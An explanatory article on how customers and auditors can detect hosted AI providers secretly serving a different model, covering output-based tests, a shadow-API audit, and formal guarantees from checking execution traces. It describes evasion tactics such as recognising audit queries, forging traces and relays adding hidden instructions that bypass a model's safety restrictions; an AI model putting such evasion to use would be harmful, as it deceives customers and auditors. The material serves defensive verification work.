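# Detecting Model Substitution in Hosted AI Services: Other-Model Soundness and Trace Separation

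## How a provider can swap models, and what customers can check today

Many AI models are too large to run on their users' own computers, so users pay a company to run them on its machines. The customer picks a model by name from a price list, sends a question over the internet, and gets text back. Running a trained model on an input is called *inference*, and this service is called *hosted inference*. Customers can't reliably tell from the text which model produced it, so the company can bill for one model and run another, a practice called *model substitution*.

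The *provider* is the company that runs the model and returns the answers. The *verifier* is whoever checks on the provider, either a customer or an outside auditor. The *advertised model*, $M$, is the one the provider names and bills for. A *substitute model*, $M'$, is a different model that the provider runs instead.

Verifiers today usually have only the model's text output to examine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider also record the model's intermediate calculations, so that the verifier can check a small random part of that record against the advertised model.

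### From a question to an answer

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units called neurons, usually stacked in layers. The input, turned into numbers, fills the first layer. Every later neuron takes the numbers from the neurons that feed it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*. In symbols, the activation of neuron $j$ is

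$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where $i$ runs over the neurons feeding $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $\phi$ is the fixed function. A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed neuron $j$ through weights 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is 0.7, and so is the activation. In another model, with weights 0.4 and −0.3 in the same places, the same inputs give 0.5.

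Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed. Two models can share a design and differ only in their weights. The "7B" in a name like Llama-2-7B means the model has roughly seven billion weights.

In an image classifier the last layer holds one score for each category. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer holds one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The provider's software turns them into probabilities, giving token $v$ with logit $\ell_v$ the probability

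$$q_T(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. A low $T$ puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high $T$ spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as an alternation between smooth arithmetic and abrupt choices. A tiny rounding difference in the logits can change which token is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ. Two runs of the same model can therefore produce different answers even when the provider is honest, which makes comparing texts harder than it sounds.

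The *execution trace* is the list of all activations the network computes for one query, including those in the output layer. Customers of a hosted service never see it.

### Why a provider might run something else

The obvious motive for substituting a model is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs the 70-billion-weight model from the same family. A provider can also keep the advertised model but quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. Or it may reroute requests to another variant when the advertised one is busy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such load balancing can be well intentioned, but customers still don't get what they paid for, and researchers may publish results about a model they did not test.

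Some motives for swapping models have little to do with cost. Anchuri and colleagues mention *fairwashing*, in which a provider serves a biased model to the public and switches to an unbiased one for audits. A provider might also get one model certified as trained on lawful data and then serve another. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise concerns about relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. A relay could serve a version with harmful further training (*fine-tuning*), or add hidden instructions that bypass the model's safety restrictions. Hidden instructions strictly change the input rather than the model itself, but the customer still gets a less restricted system.

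An endpoint (the address at which a provider offers one particular model) can also behave unexpectedly without a swap or bad intent. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lists watermarking, which plants a statistical mark in the text, and mistakes in implementing settings such as temperature. Providers can also reroute requests openly. Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to a Chinese-language news summary, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026). All of these can change the text a customer receives, so a test that detects a change does not by itself establish fraud.

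### The shadow-API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that substitution happens in practice. An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a service. In the paper, a *shadow API* is a third-party service that resells access to well-known models, gets around the official regional restrictions, and does not document where its answers come from.

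The team began its search for such services with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 projects called language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow service. The team then searched GitHub for other code that called the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services turned up. It found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

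Detailed tests between September and December 2025 covered eight models on each of three of the services, for a total of 24 endpoints. The main identity test was LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the reference model whose replies are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but their replies were unusually different from those of the official version.

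The team also built six test endpoints, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. If those rates carry over, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so 11 failures are very unlikely to be chance. The individual labels are less reliable. LLMmap identified two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tasks. It is hard to believe that a nine-billion-parameter model comes that close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and the label may simply be wrong. In two other mismatches, LLMmap identified a *larger* model from the same family as the advertised one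 (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), a swap no provider would make to save money.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a claim about which model ran, not as proof. They draw no conclusion about the operators' intent and do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test in depth.

The largest accuracy loss in the audit occurred on three shadow services whose fingerprints all matched the advertised model, Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the model scored 83.82% through Google's official API and about 37% through each of the three services. The team conjectures that the services ran the right weights but, to save money, switched off or shortened the model's "thinking" (the intermediate reasoning before an answer). In a regression over the 24 endpoints, a service's price relative to the official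 rate did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

### Tests on the text alone

Cai and colleagues set the problem up as a statistical test. For any prompt $x$, a model and its settings define a probability for every possible reply $y$. The verifier wants to decide between

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_M(y \mid x) \text{ for all prompts } x$$

and the alternative, $H_1$, that the two differ for some prompts. $P_{\text{actual}}$ is whatever the provider really serves. The verifier can draw samples from it by sending requests, and can draw samples from $P_M$ by running $M$ or by using a source they trust.

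Gao and colleagues had already built a test of this kind. It collects replies from each side and scores how much any two replies resemble each other, position by position. It then adds together the average resemblance within each collection and subtracts twice the average resemblance between the two. If both collections come from the same distribution, the result should be near zero. In the summer of 2024, Gao's team applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and flagged 11, at under a dollar per audit. Some were as far from Meta's own weights as a different model would have been. But the team could not tell from the test whether the cause was a swap, quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented setting.

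Nor does it cope well with a provider that is trying to hide. Cai and colleagues simulated one that answers only some requests with a quantised copy. With a fifth of the replies coming from the copy, the test's *power*, meaning its chance of catching a deviation that is really there, fell to about 5%, which is also how often it accuses an honest provider by accident. They tried other methods as well:

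- Classifiers trained to tell the replies of a quantised model from the original's did no better than a coin toss.
- Asking the model who it is fails once the provider adds an instruction such as "You are LLaMA".
- Standard benchmark questions are public, so a provider can recognise them, send those to the real $M$ and give everyone else $M'$.
- Even with the randomness off, so that the top-scoring token always wins, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those of a local copy across 100 queries.

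Some providers also return the probabilities of the generated tokens. Cai and colleagues found these to be a much stronger signal of substitution than the text. However, the verifier needs their own copy of $M$ to compare against, and a provider can stop returning the probabilities.

The newest output-only tests do considerably better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the case where a provider swaps only a small share of requests. Detection is difficult because honest providers also differ from one another. They use different temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens at different points, penalise repetition or add default instructions, mostly without documenting it. Comparing an endpoint with one standard version of $M$ will therefore flag honest providers, but loosening the test enough to pass them all may leave it unable to detect substitution. When Mei and colleagues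 recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, its power against 10% substitution with 200 requests was zero.

API-TAIL needs the weights of $M$, so it works only for models whose weights are public. The verifier sends ordinary prompts, collects the replies, and runs $M$ locally over each one to see how surprising $M$ would have found it. At position $t$ of a reply, $M$'s logits give some probability to the token $y_t$ that actually appears there. The surprisal is

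$$s_t(T) = -\log q_{t,T}(y_t)$$

which is large for a token that $M$ thought unlikely. The same logits also give the average surprisal $H_t(T)$ to expect at that position and its variance $\sigma_t^2(T)$. The score of the whole reply is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

If $M$ wrote the reply at temperature $T$, then $z$ roughly follows a standard bell curve, and values above 3 are rare.

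The verifier does not know $T$, so it picks the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores across the batch closest to zero. This step provides most of the test's ability to tell unusual settings from substitution. An honest provider's unusual settings shift the scores of all the replies together, and the fitted temperature corrects for much of that shift. If a substitute answers one request in ten, however, individual replies have outlying scores, and no single temperature can correct those without making the other replies fit worse. The verifier then counts the replies with $z > 3$ and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated replies from $M$ under 16 to 19 plausible honest configurations, found for each one the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, and took the largest.

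The thresholds were between 5 and 8 replies in 200. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, so the alarm goes off only if roughly a third or more of those look very unlike the original model's replies.

Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, serving either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate on any of them was 6.9%. For the substitution trials they mixed real replies from other models into batches of genuine ones. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of one of the advertised models, as these figures for Qwen3.8-27B show:

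| Substitute answering 10% of requests | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling the budget to 400 requests raises the 0.33 to 0.62 and the 0.42 to 0.71 but leaves the 0.00 unchanged. On long replies from the developer's platform, the previous release was almost undetectable at every budget, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. An audit costs less than 16 US cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, so cost is not what limits detection.

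The false-alarm figure assumes that those 26 providers are honest, but nobody outside them knows what they really run. Mei and colleagues classed them as honest based on their published details and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. The team also excluded ten endpoints that had heavily quantised weights, injected instructions or ignored settings. API-TAIL flagged one of these, whose provider openly documents adding its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

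A verifier cannot compute surprisals for closed models, but it can still compare how they tend to answer. Miao and colleagues ask an endpoint to make trivial choices, such as picking a number at random from a list, because each model favours certain options. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each. They tested all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a different substitute, drawn from 16 models. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, at 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. A relay can evade the test by recognising the questions and sending them to the real model. Changed settings can also cause false alarms. When the team gave GPT-6 Sol a persona, or told it to prefer the last option, the test rejected the genuine model every time.

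*AgentProv* (2026) reports the same kind of false accusation when honest providers add their own instructions. To avoid this, it compares which software tools a model calls in a given situation instead of the text the model writes. This method flagged all 630 substituted pairs in the paper's tests.

### What a trace would add

A customer can therefore find out quite cheaply whether a provider is substituting models on a large scale, at least for models with public weights or a trustworthy official endpoint to compare against. None of these tests can verify a single answer, because they rely on evidence accumulated over hundreds of replies. If 90% of the requests went to $M$, a customer with one piece of medical advice cannot tell whether $M$ wrote it, because even if another model did, $M$ might well have written the same words.

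The execution trace is tied to a single query. For a given query, $M$'s weights determine every activation leading to the logits, up to rounding error. In the earlier example of the neuron with inputs 2 and 1, a provider that ran the other model and truthfully submitted its trace would report an activation of 0.5, but anyone who knows $M$'s weights can calculate that it should have been 0.7. A single mismatch too large to be rounding error is evidence about this answer, regardless of how the provider handled other requests. The check also doesn't require guessing the temperature, because the activations are computed before the random draw.

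The verifier also needs two things that tests on text don't require. The first is the provider's cooperation. The provider has to keep the activations, fix them in advance with a *commitment* (a short digest that stops it from changing them later), and reveal the entries the verifier asks for. In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the provider reveals these entries unencrypted, which leaks some information about the model, and a company that keeps its model secret may object to that. Guo and colleagues' scheme keeps the model confidential and requires proofs for only a few randomly chosen answers, which reduces the service's throughput by about 1%, but it also needs the provider's cooperation. The anonymous resellers in the shadow-API audit have little reason to cooperate, and a reseller that only forwards requests never has the activations.

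The verifier also needs a trusted record of the advertised model's weights to check the activations against. Anchuri and colleagues assume that a commitment to the weights is published in a public repository once training ends. Anyone can download an open model's weights and recompute the commitment, but customers of a closed model have to take the developer's word that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

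## What other-model soundness guarantees

Even if a provider cooperates and the published commitment belongs to the advertised model, a test that checks only a small part of each trace may miss some substitutions. Anchuri and colleagues define *other-model soundness* as a limit on how often this happens. Several conditions in the definition determine which substitutions the guarantee covers.

### The definition

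A *tester* takes a query $x$, looks up the entries it needs in $M$'s weights and in the trace the provider submitted, and then accepts or rejects. It must satisfy *correctness*, meaning it always accepts the real trace of $M$. This definition doesn't allow for rounding error, so a working system also has to accept small mismatches.

Now let the provider run $M'$ and truthfully submit its trace, $t_{M'}(x)$. The tester has $(\delta, \varepsilon)$ other-model soundness if

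$$\Pr\big[\,\Delta(M(x), M'(x)) > \delta \;\text{ and the tester accepts } t_{M'}(x)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, it is rare that a substitute's output is more than $\delta$ away from $M$'s and the tester still accepts. The probability is over the random choice of $M$, $M'$ and $x$ from distributions $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{D}'$ and $\mathcal{Q}$ respectively, and of the entries the tester looks up.

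$\mathcal{D}$ describes which models a provider might advertise, and $\mathcal{D}'$ which ones it might run instead. Either can consist of a single model. A regulator worried about one model trained on forbidden data could put only that model in $\mathcal{D}'$. More broadly, $\mathcal{D}'$ could instead contain every model of a given design that a given training procedure could produce from a list of plausible datasets. Anchuri and colleagues assume that $M$ and $M'$ share a design, because that is the harder case for the verifier.

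The value $\varepsilon$ is an average over $\mathcal{Q}$, the distribution of queries the verifier expects. If 1% of queries are medical, a tester that misses every substitution on medical queries can still satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

$\Delta$ measures how far apart two outputs are, but the definition doesn't specify which measure to use. For a language model, Anchuri and colleagues suggest treating the next-token probabilities as the output. One query is then a single next-token prediction, so a 500-token answer involves 500 queries. Suppose $M$ gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $M'$ gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Half the sum of the absolute differences, a common measure, is 0.1. With $\delta = 0.2$, these outputs count as the same, even though the two models could easily produce different words.

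The definition also doesn't cover the random draw that then selects the token. A provider could run $M$, submit the true trace and then pick whichever plausible token it liked. One remedy is for the customer to supply the random seed, which makes the draw repeatable. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) required this for outsourced jobs that involve randomness.

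Finally, the formula bounds the chance that two things happen together: the outputs are far apart, and the tester accepts. A verifier would probably rather know how often the tester accepts *when* the outputs are far apart, which can be much more often:

$$\Pr[\text{accepts} \mid \text{far apart}] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Pr[\text{far apart}]}$$

When $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the outputs are far apart on 20% of queries, the tester accepts at most 5% of those queries. If the outputs are far apart on only 2% of queries, it may accept up to half of those. If they are far apart on less than 1%, a tester that accepts everything satisfies the definition.

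### Two stronger guarantees

Other-model soundness assumes that the provider lies about which model it ran but reports the trace truthfully. Anchuri and colleagues also define two guarantees that do not rely on this assumption.

| Guarantee | Who chooses the output | Who chooses the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | The substitute computes it | The substitute computes it |
| Strong other-model soundness | The substitute computes it | The provider, as long as it ends in that output |
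| Full soundness | The provider | The provider |

Full soundness implies strong other-model soundness, which in turn implies other-model soundness, because a tester that catches a provider with more freedom also catches one with less. Under full soundness, the provider may submit anything, including a forged trace that ends in a substitute model's output. Under strong other-model soundness, it may forge such a trace or submit the substitute's real trace, which is the only option under other-model soundness.

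The reverse implications don't hold. Suppose a tester checks one random neuron per layer by recomputing its activation from $M$'s weights and the claimed activations that feed it (a *local check*). A provider with complete freedom can compute $M$'s trace correctly up to some layer, change one activation there by enough to make the output wrong, and compute everything afterwards correctly from the changed value. Only that neuron fails its local check, and in a layer of $N$ neurons the tester picks it with probability $1/N$, or about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096, the hidden width of Llama-2-7B. The same tester could do well against the real trace of a substitute, where many neurons would fail. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem, and their evidence for the strong version comes from trying particular forgeries.

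They claim more for classifiers with two classes, remarking that the analysis of other-model soundness "trivially extends to full soundness" because a dishonest provider can only flip the answer. This is correct as far as the output goes. If $M$ answers "dog", the only false answer is "cat", and any substitute that disagrees with $M$ also answers "cat", so the provider gains nothing from being free to choose the output.

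But full soundness also allows the provider to make up the trace, and a trace that must end in "cat" can contain almost anything before that. The one-activation trick also works on a two-class classifier. So the remark reduces full soundness only to *strong* other-model soundness, and even that requires the family of substitutes to include a model that misclassifies the image in question.

### Substitutes that the guarantee misses

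If $M'$ agrees with $M$ to within $\delta$ on a query, running $M'$ does not count as a violation on that query, however much money the provider saved. Compressed models often agree with their originals. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, converted the small language model TinyLlama to fixed-point arithmetic to produce proofs about it. Over 334,705 positions in a standard text collection, the converted model's top token matched the original's about 85% of the time. If the verifier counts outputs as different only when the top tokens differ, a provider that secretly ran such a version would commit no violation on about 85% of predictions.

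If the models agreed at each position independently with probability 0.85, the chance of 20 matches in a row would be $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. Nearly every answer would then contain at least one prediction that the guarantee covers, but the verifier would have to check one of those predictions.

Milder compression may change a model's outputs very little. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that none of three tests on outputs could reliably distinguish 8-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B from the originals. A verifier could set $\delta$ low enough to count such small differences, but would then need a tester that detects them. The activations may differ measurably even where the outputs agree, so a tester might still reject the substitute, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

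Anchuri and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that many applications can tolerate small deviations. That seems fair for a customer who mainly wants a good answer. But a customer who objects to paying full price for a cheaper model loses money on every query, even when the two models' answers match.

The guarantee is also an average over $\mathcal{D}'$, whereas a real provider chooses its substitute. Suppose $\mathcal{D}'$ contains 100 equally likely models, and the tester always catches 99 of them and never catches the last. The definition holds with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, yet a provider that finds the last model can use it for every query without being caught. Verifiers can avoid this by requiring the bound for each model separately, but the bound still won't cover models nobody thought to include. Anchuri and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds from the worst result over perhaps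 five to ten substitutes, which is a small sample for finding a rare exception.

### The three scenarios

Anchuri and colleagues describe three situations where they think other-model soundness would be useful. Whether it applies depends on how far apart the outputs are, and the answer differs for each situation.

The most obvious case is a provider that runs a cheaper model. A smaller model from the same family will probably give quite different outputs, at least on hard questions. But it has fewer neurons, so its real trace doesn't fit $M$'s layout and the verifier would reject it immediately. A provider that expects checks would have to make up a trace, and only strong other-model soundness helps against that. A quantised copy has the right layout, so the provider can submit its real trace, but its outputs may be too close to $M$'s for the definition to cover it. In a footnote, Anchuri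 and colleagues say they expect to detect quantised or distilled models only if the output distributions differ enough on typical queries. The definition fits best when the substitute has $M$'s layout and is clearly worse, as a very heavily quantised copy might be.

Another provider might run a version of $M$ without its safety training, to avoid annoying users with refusals. According to research that Anchuri and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples can remove the safety training, and doing so for a 70-billion-weight model costs under $200. They argue that such models produce "fundamentally different" output distributions. That is plausible for harmful requests, which one model refuses and the other answers, but the two may respond almost identically to a request for a soup recipe. The guarantee therefore covers the dangerous difference only if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains enough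 harmful requests. If they make up one query in a thousand and the models agree on everything else, every tester satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

In the last scenario, the provider serves a model trained on data it had no right to use in place of one that an auditor certified as properly licensed. The definition fits this scenario worst. The two training sets may overlap heavily, and nothing ensures that the models' outputs differ by more than $\delta$ on most queries. More importantly, a copyright holder would object to the unlicensed model even if it gave exactly the same answers as the licensed one.

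### Detection over many queries

A check that often misses can still be useful, because providers answer a great many queries. Suppose a provider sends 10% of queries to a substitute, and a check catches half of the substituted ones. A check on a random query then succeeds with probability $p = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent checks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

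The probability of at least one detection in 59 checks is $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951$. On average, the first detection comes at the twentieth check.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, give a handy approximation. For a substituted share $\sigma$, a catch rate $r$ and an acceptable chance $m$ of missing the provider altogether, the number of checks needed is about

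$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/m)}{\sigma r}$$

The calculation was derived for tests on text, but it also applies to traces. In the example, it gives 60 checks. The number of checks is inversely proportional to the share of queries substituted, so detecting a provider that substitutes only 1% of queries takes about 600.

These are numbers of checks, and the number of queries may be far larger. If the verifier checks one query in a thousand, 59 checks take about 59,000 queries, of which the substitute answers roughly 5,900. This does little for a customer who cares about one particular answer, because even if the verifier checks that answer, the chance of catching a substitute is only 50%.

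False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly rejects $M$ at most once in 1,200 times, the total risk of accusing an honest provider over 60 checks stays below 5%.

The chance that a check detects an error depends on how much of the trace is wrong. Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and prove the arithmetic in the two end pieces and three random others. If one of the 161 middle pieces is wrong, an audit finds it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. It takes 37 audits to reach a 50% chance of detection and 160 to reach 95%. If eight middle pieces are wrong and the audit samples 20 at random, a single audit finds an error about 66% of the time.

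### When checks are not independent

The formula assumes that every check has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. A provider can violate this assumption in several ways.

The provider can answer honestly when a query looks like an audit, such as a benchmark question. Cai and colleagues note that repeated prompts can also reveal an audit. The substituted share among *checked* queries may then be close to zero, and more checks of the same kind won't help. If the verifier picks which ordinary queries to check after the provider has answered them and committed to the traces, the provider can't know in time which ones to answer honestly.

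A provider can also try to influence which parts of a trace the verifier examines. Some schemes compute the random selection from the provider's own commitment to save a round of messages. Lim and Yong showed that a provider can then forge a trace, see which parts would be checked, and start again if the selection is unfavourable. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With their settings for the 70-billion-weight model, a provider with one wrong piece would need 1.02 attempts on average, because the first selection almost always misses it. To prevent this, the verifier must supply the randomness after the provider has committed and accept only one commitment per query. A provider that can refuse an unfavourable check, or claim a fault and retry, gains the same advantage unless the verifier counts refusals as failures.

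Checks can be dependent without any trickery. Lim and Yong's method can pack twelve customers' requests into one proof, but all twelve share one random selection, so they count as one check. Zhang, Zhang and Qin point out that when the model's randomness is turned off, repeating a query adds no evidence, because the reply is always the same. A trace check can examine different neurons when a query is repeated, but if the two models agree on that query, the guarantee doesn't cover any of the repeats.

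Average catch rates can also mislead. A catch rate of 50% might mean the test catches every substitution on long prompts and none on short ones. A customer who sends only short prompts would then never detect a substitution, no matter how many times they ran the test.

### Deterrence by penalty

If the provider cares only about money, the verifier may not need a high chance of detection, as long as cheating doesn't pay. Let $s$ be the saving from substituting one query, $c$ the chance that the verifier checks it, $r$ the chance that the check catches the substitution, and $F$ the penalty. Cheating loses money on average if

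$$s < c \, r \, F$$

Suppose the provider saves 0.2 cents per substituted query, the verifier checks one query in a thousand, and a check catches a substitution half the time. Then any penalty above $4 per detected substitution makes cheating unprofitable on average. This threshold doesn't depend on the share of queries substituted, because a provider that cheats twice as often doubles both its savings and its expected penalties. A refund would be a large enough penalty only if a single query cost more than $4.

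*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) uses essentially this condition for services where the provider puts down a deposit and loses a fraction of it when caught. In that model an audit always exposes cheating, so $r = 1$. Each penalty is a fraction of the remaining deposit, so the deterrent weakens each time the provider is caught. In the example above, a provider that would lose half of a $10 deposit risks $5 the first time and $2.50 the second, which is below the $4 needed.

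Substitutes that usually agree with $M$ are a problem here too, because they are caught less often and deterring them takes a larger penalty. Belenkiy and colleagues studied a "boss" who pays contractors for computing jobs, re-does a random fraction of them, and fines wrong answers. If a contractor's shortcut gives the right answer with probability $q$, the chance of catching it falls from $c$ to $c(1-q)$. If a trace test misses a substitute whenever the substitute's output matches $M$'s, and the outputs match 85% of the time, the $4 penalty has to rise to about $27.

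Belenkiy and colleagues also worked out how large a fine is needed by a boss who doesn't know the contractor's costs. If the boss checks 5% of jobs and wants at least 90% of answers to be right, a fine of 199 times the payment is enough. They also show that even then, a rational contractor will use the cheapest method that is right 90% of the time. Penalties for wrong outputs can therefore lead a provider to use substitutes that other-model soundness doesn't cover.

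Their solution was to have the contractor also submit a hash, a short digest, of every intermediate result, so that a right answer reached by the wrong method still fails. Under their assumptions, this reduces the required fine to 20 times the payment. The hash resembles a commitment to a trace, but to check it the boss has to repeat the entire job and get exactly the same numbers, which is difficult when an honest contractor's computer rounds differently.

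Barely meeting the inequality may not be enough in practice. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018), which concerns payment schemes that reward correct computation, notes that an honest provider may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and that this difference may be too small to motivate real providers. The saving $s$ also has to include every benefit of cheating. A provider that serves a model without safety training to attract users may gain far more than it saves on computing.

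Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. In Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme, the boss gives work only to contractors with enough credit to pay the fine. Most of the shadow services in the audit described earlier were run by people with no verifiable identity. Unless the operator had put down a deposit, a customer who caught a service cheating could do little more than stop using it.

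## Trace separation, and how it leads to the guarantee

Other-model soundness is defined in terms of outputs, but a tester mostly checks activations inside the network. This works only if a substitute with a wrong output also has enough wrong activations for a small sample to find one. Anchuri and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions. First, models whose outputs are far apart must also have traces that are far apart, a property they call *trace separation*. Second, some test must be able to recognise a distant trace from a few of its entries. They give a short proof that the two conditions together imply other-model soundness, but both conditions are less straightforward than they look.

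### Three numbers

As before, $M$, $M'$ and $x$ are random draws from $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{D}'$ and $\mathcal{Q}$, and $t_M(x)$ is the real trace of $M$ on $x$. The distributions satisfy trace separation with parameters $(\delta_{\text{out}}, \delta_{\text{trace}}, \varepsilon_{\text{sep}})$ if

$$\Pr\big[\,\Delta(M(x), M'(x)) \ge \delta_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta(t_M(x), t_{M'}(x)) \ge \delta_{\text{trace}}\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$$

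Here $\Delta$ stands for two measures, one for outputs and one for traces. When Anchuri and colleagues explain how to estimate the thresholds, they use the Euclidean distance between logits for outputs and the average absolute difference between activations for traces.

As a small example, suppose $M$ and $M'$ each have two hidden neurons and two output neurons. On some query, $M$'s activations are 1.0, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.5, and those of $M'$ are 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, with the two outputs listed last. The outputs differ by 1.6 and 0.8, so the output distance is $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.79$. The trace distance is the average absolute difference over all four activations, $(0.2 + 0 + 1.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.65$. With an output threshold of $\delta_{\text{out}} = 1$ and a trace threshold of $\delta_{\text{trace}} = 0.1$, both distances are above their thresholds and the implication holds. If the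 outputs had been only 0.5 apart, the implication would have held for any traces, because the output distance would have been below its threshold.

The implication fails only when the outputs are far apart and the traces are close. The failure probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ limits how often that happens across all queries. Suppose that in 1,000 queries the outputs are far apart 200 times, and that in 8 of those cases the traces are close. The failure rate over all queries is 0.8%, which satisfies $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} = 0.01$, even though separation fails on 4% of the queries where the outputs are far apart.

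Raising $\delta_{\text{out}}$ makes separation easier to satisfy, but the guarantee then covers fewer substitutions. A larger $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ makes substitutions easier for the test to detect, though fewer pairs of models satisfy separation.

### Comparing networks from the inside

The idea comes from research on how to tell whether two neural networks work the same way. That research distinguishes *functional similarity*, which concerns the networks' outputs, from *representational similarity*, which concerns their intermediate activations.

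An influential paper on the representational side is *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019). It asks, among other things, whether networks of the same design learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights. Comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work, because the fifth neuron in one network has no particular connection to the fifth neuron in the other. The paper borrows a solution from neuroscience. Within each network, it measures how alike the activations are for every pair of inputs, and then asks whether the two networks agree about which inputs are alike. Let $X$ be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest form of the score is

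$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. A score of 1 means that the two networks see the same pattern of resemblances, and a score of 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets have similar early layers but different later ones, so a verifier who checks only early neurons may find little amiss.

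When Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues surveyed the field in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), there were more than 50 measures of the two kinds. Anchuri and colleagues start from one sentence in this survey, which they quote as saying that when outputs are dissimilar, "representations must be dissimilar at some layer". They leave out the second half of the sentence, which adds the condition that differences in the final classification layer must not be enough to explain the different outputs. This condition matters because if a provider retrains only $M$'s last layer, every activation before the outputs stays exactly the same, however much the answers change.

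The survey's claim is also weaker than what a verifier needs. The survey claims a difference at some layer, but doesn't specify how large it is or how many neurons it affects. Anchuri and colleagues go further and say that the internal computations "must also differ in many places". A verifier who looks at only a few places relies on there being many differences, which the survey doesn't claim.

### Why the existing measures don't help a verifier

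Anchuri and colleagues looked for an existing measure under which a large difference between two models guarantees that a few samples will reveal it, but found none.

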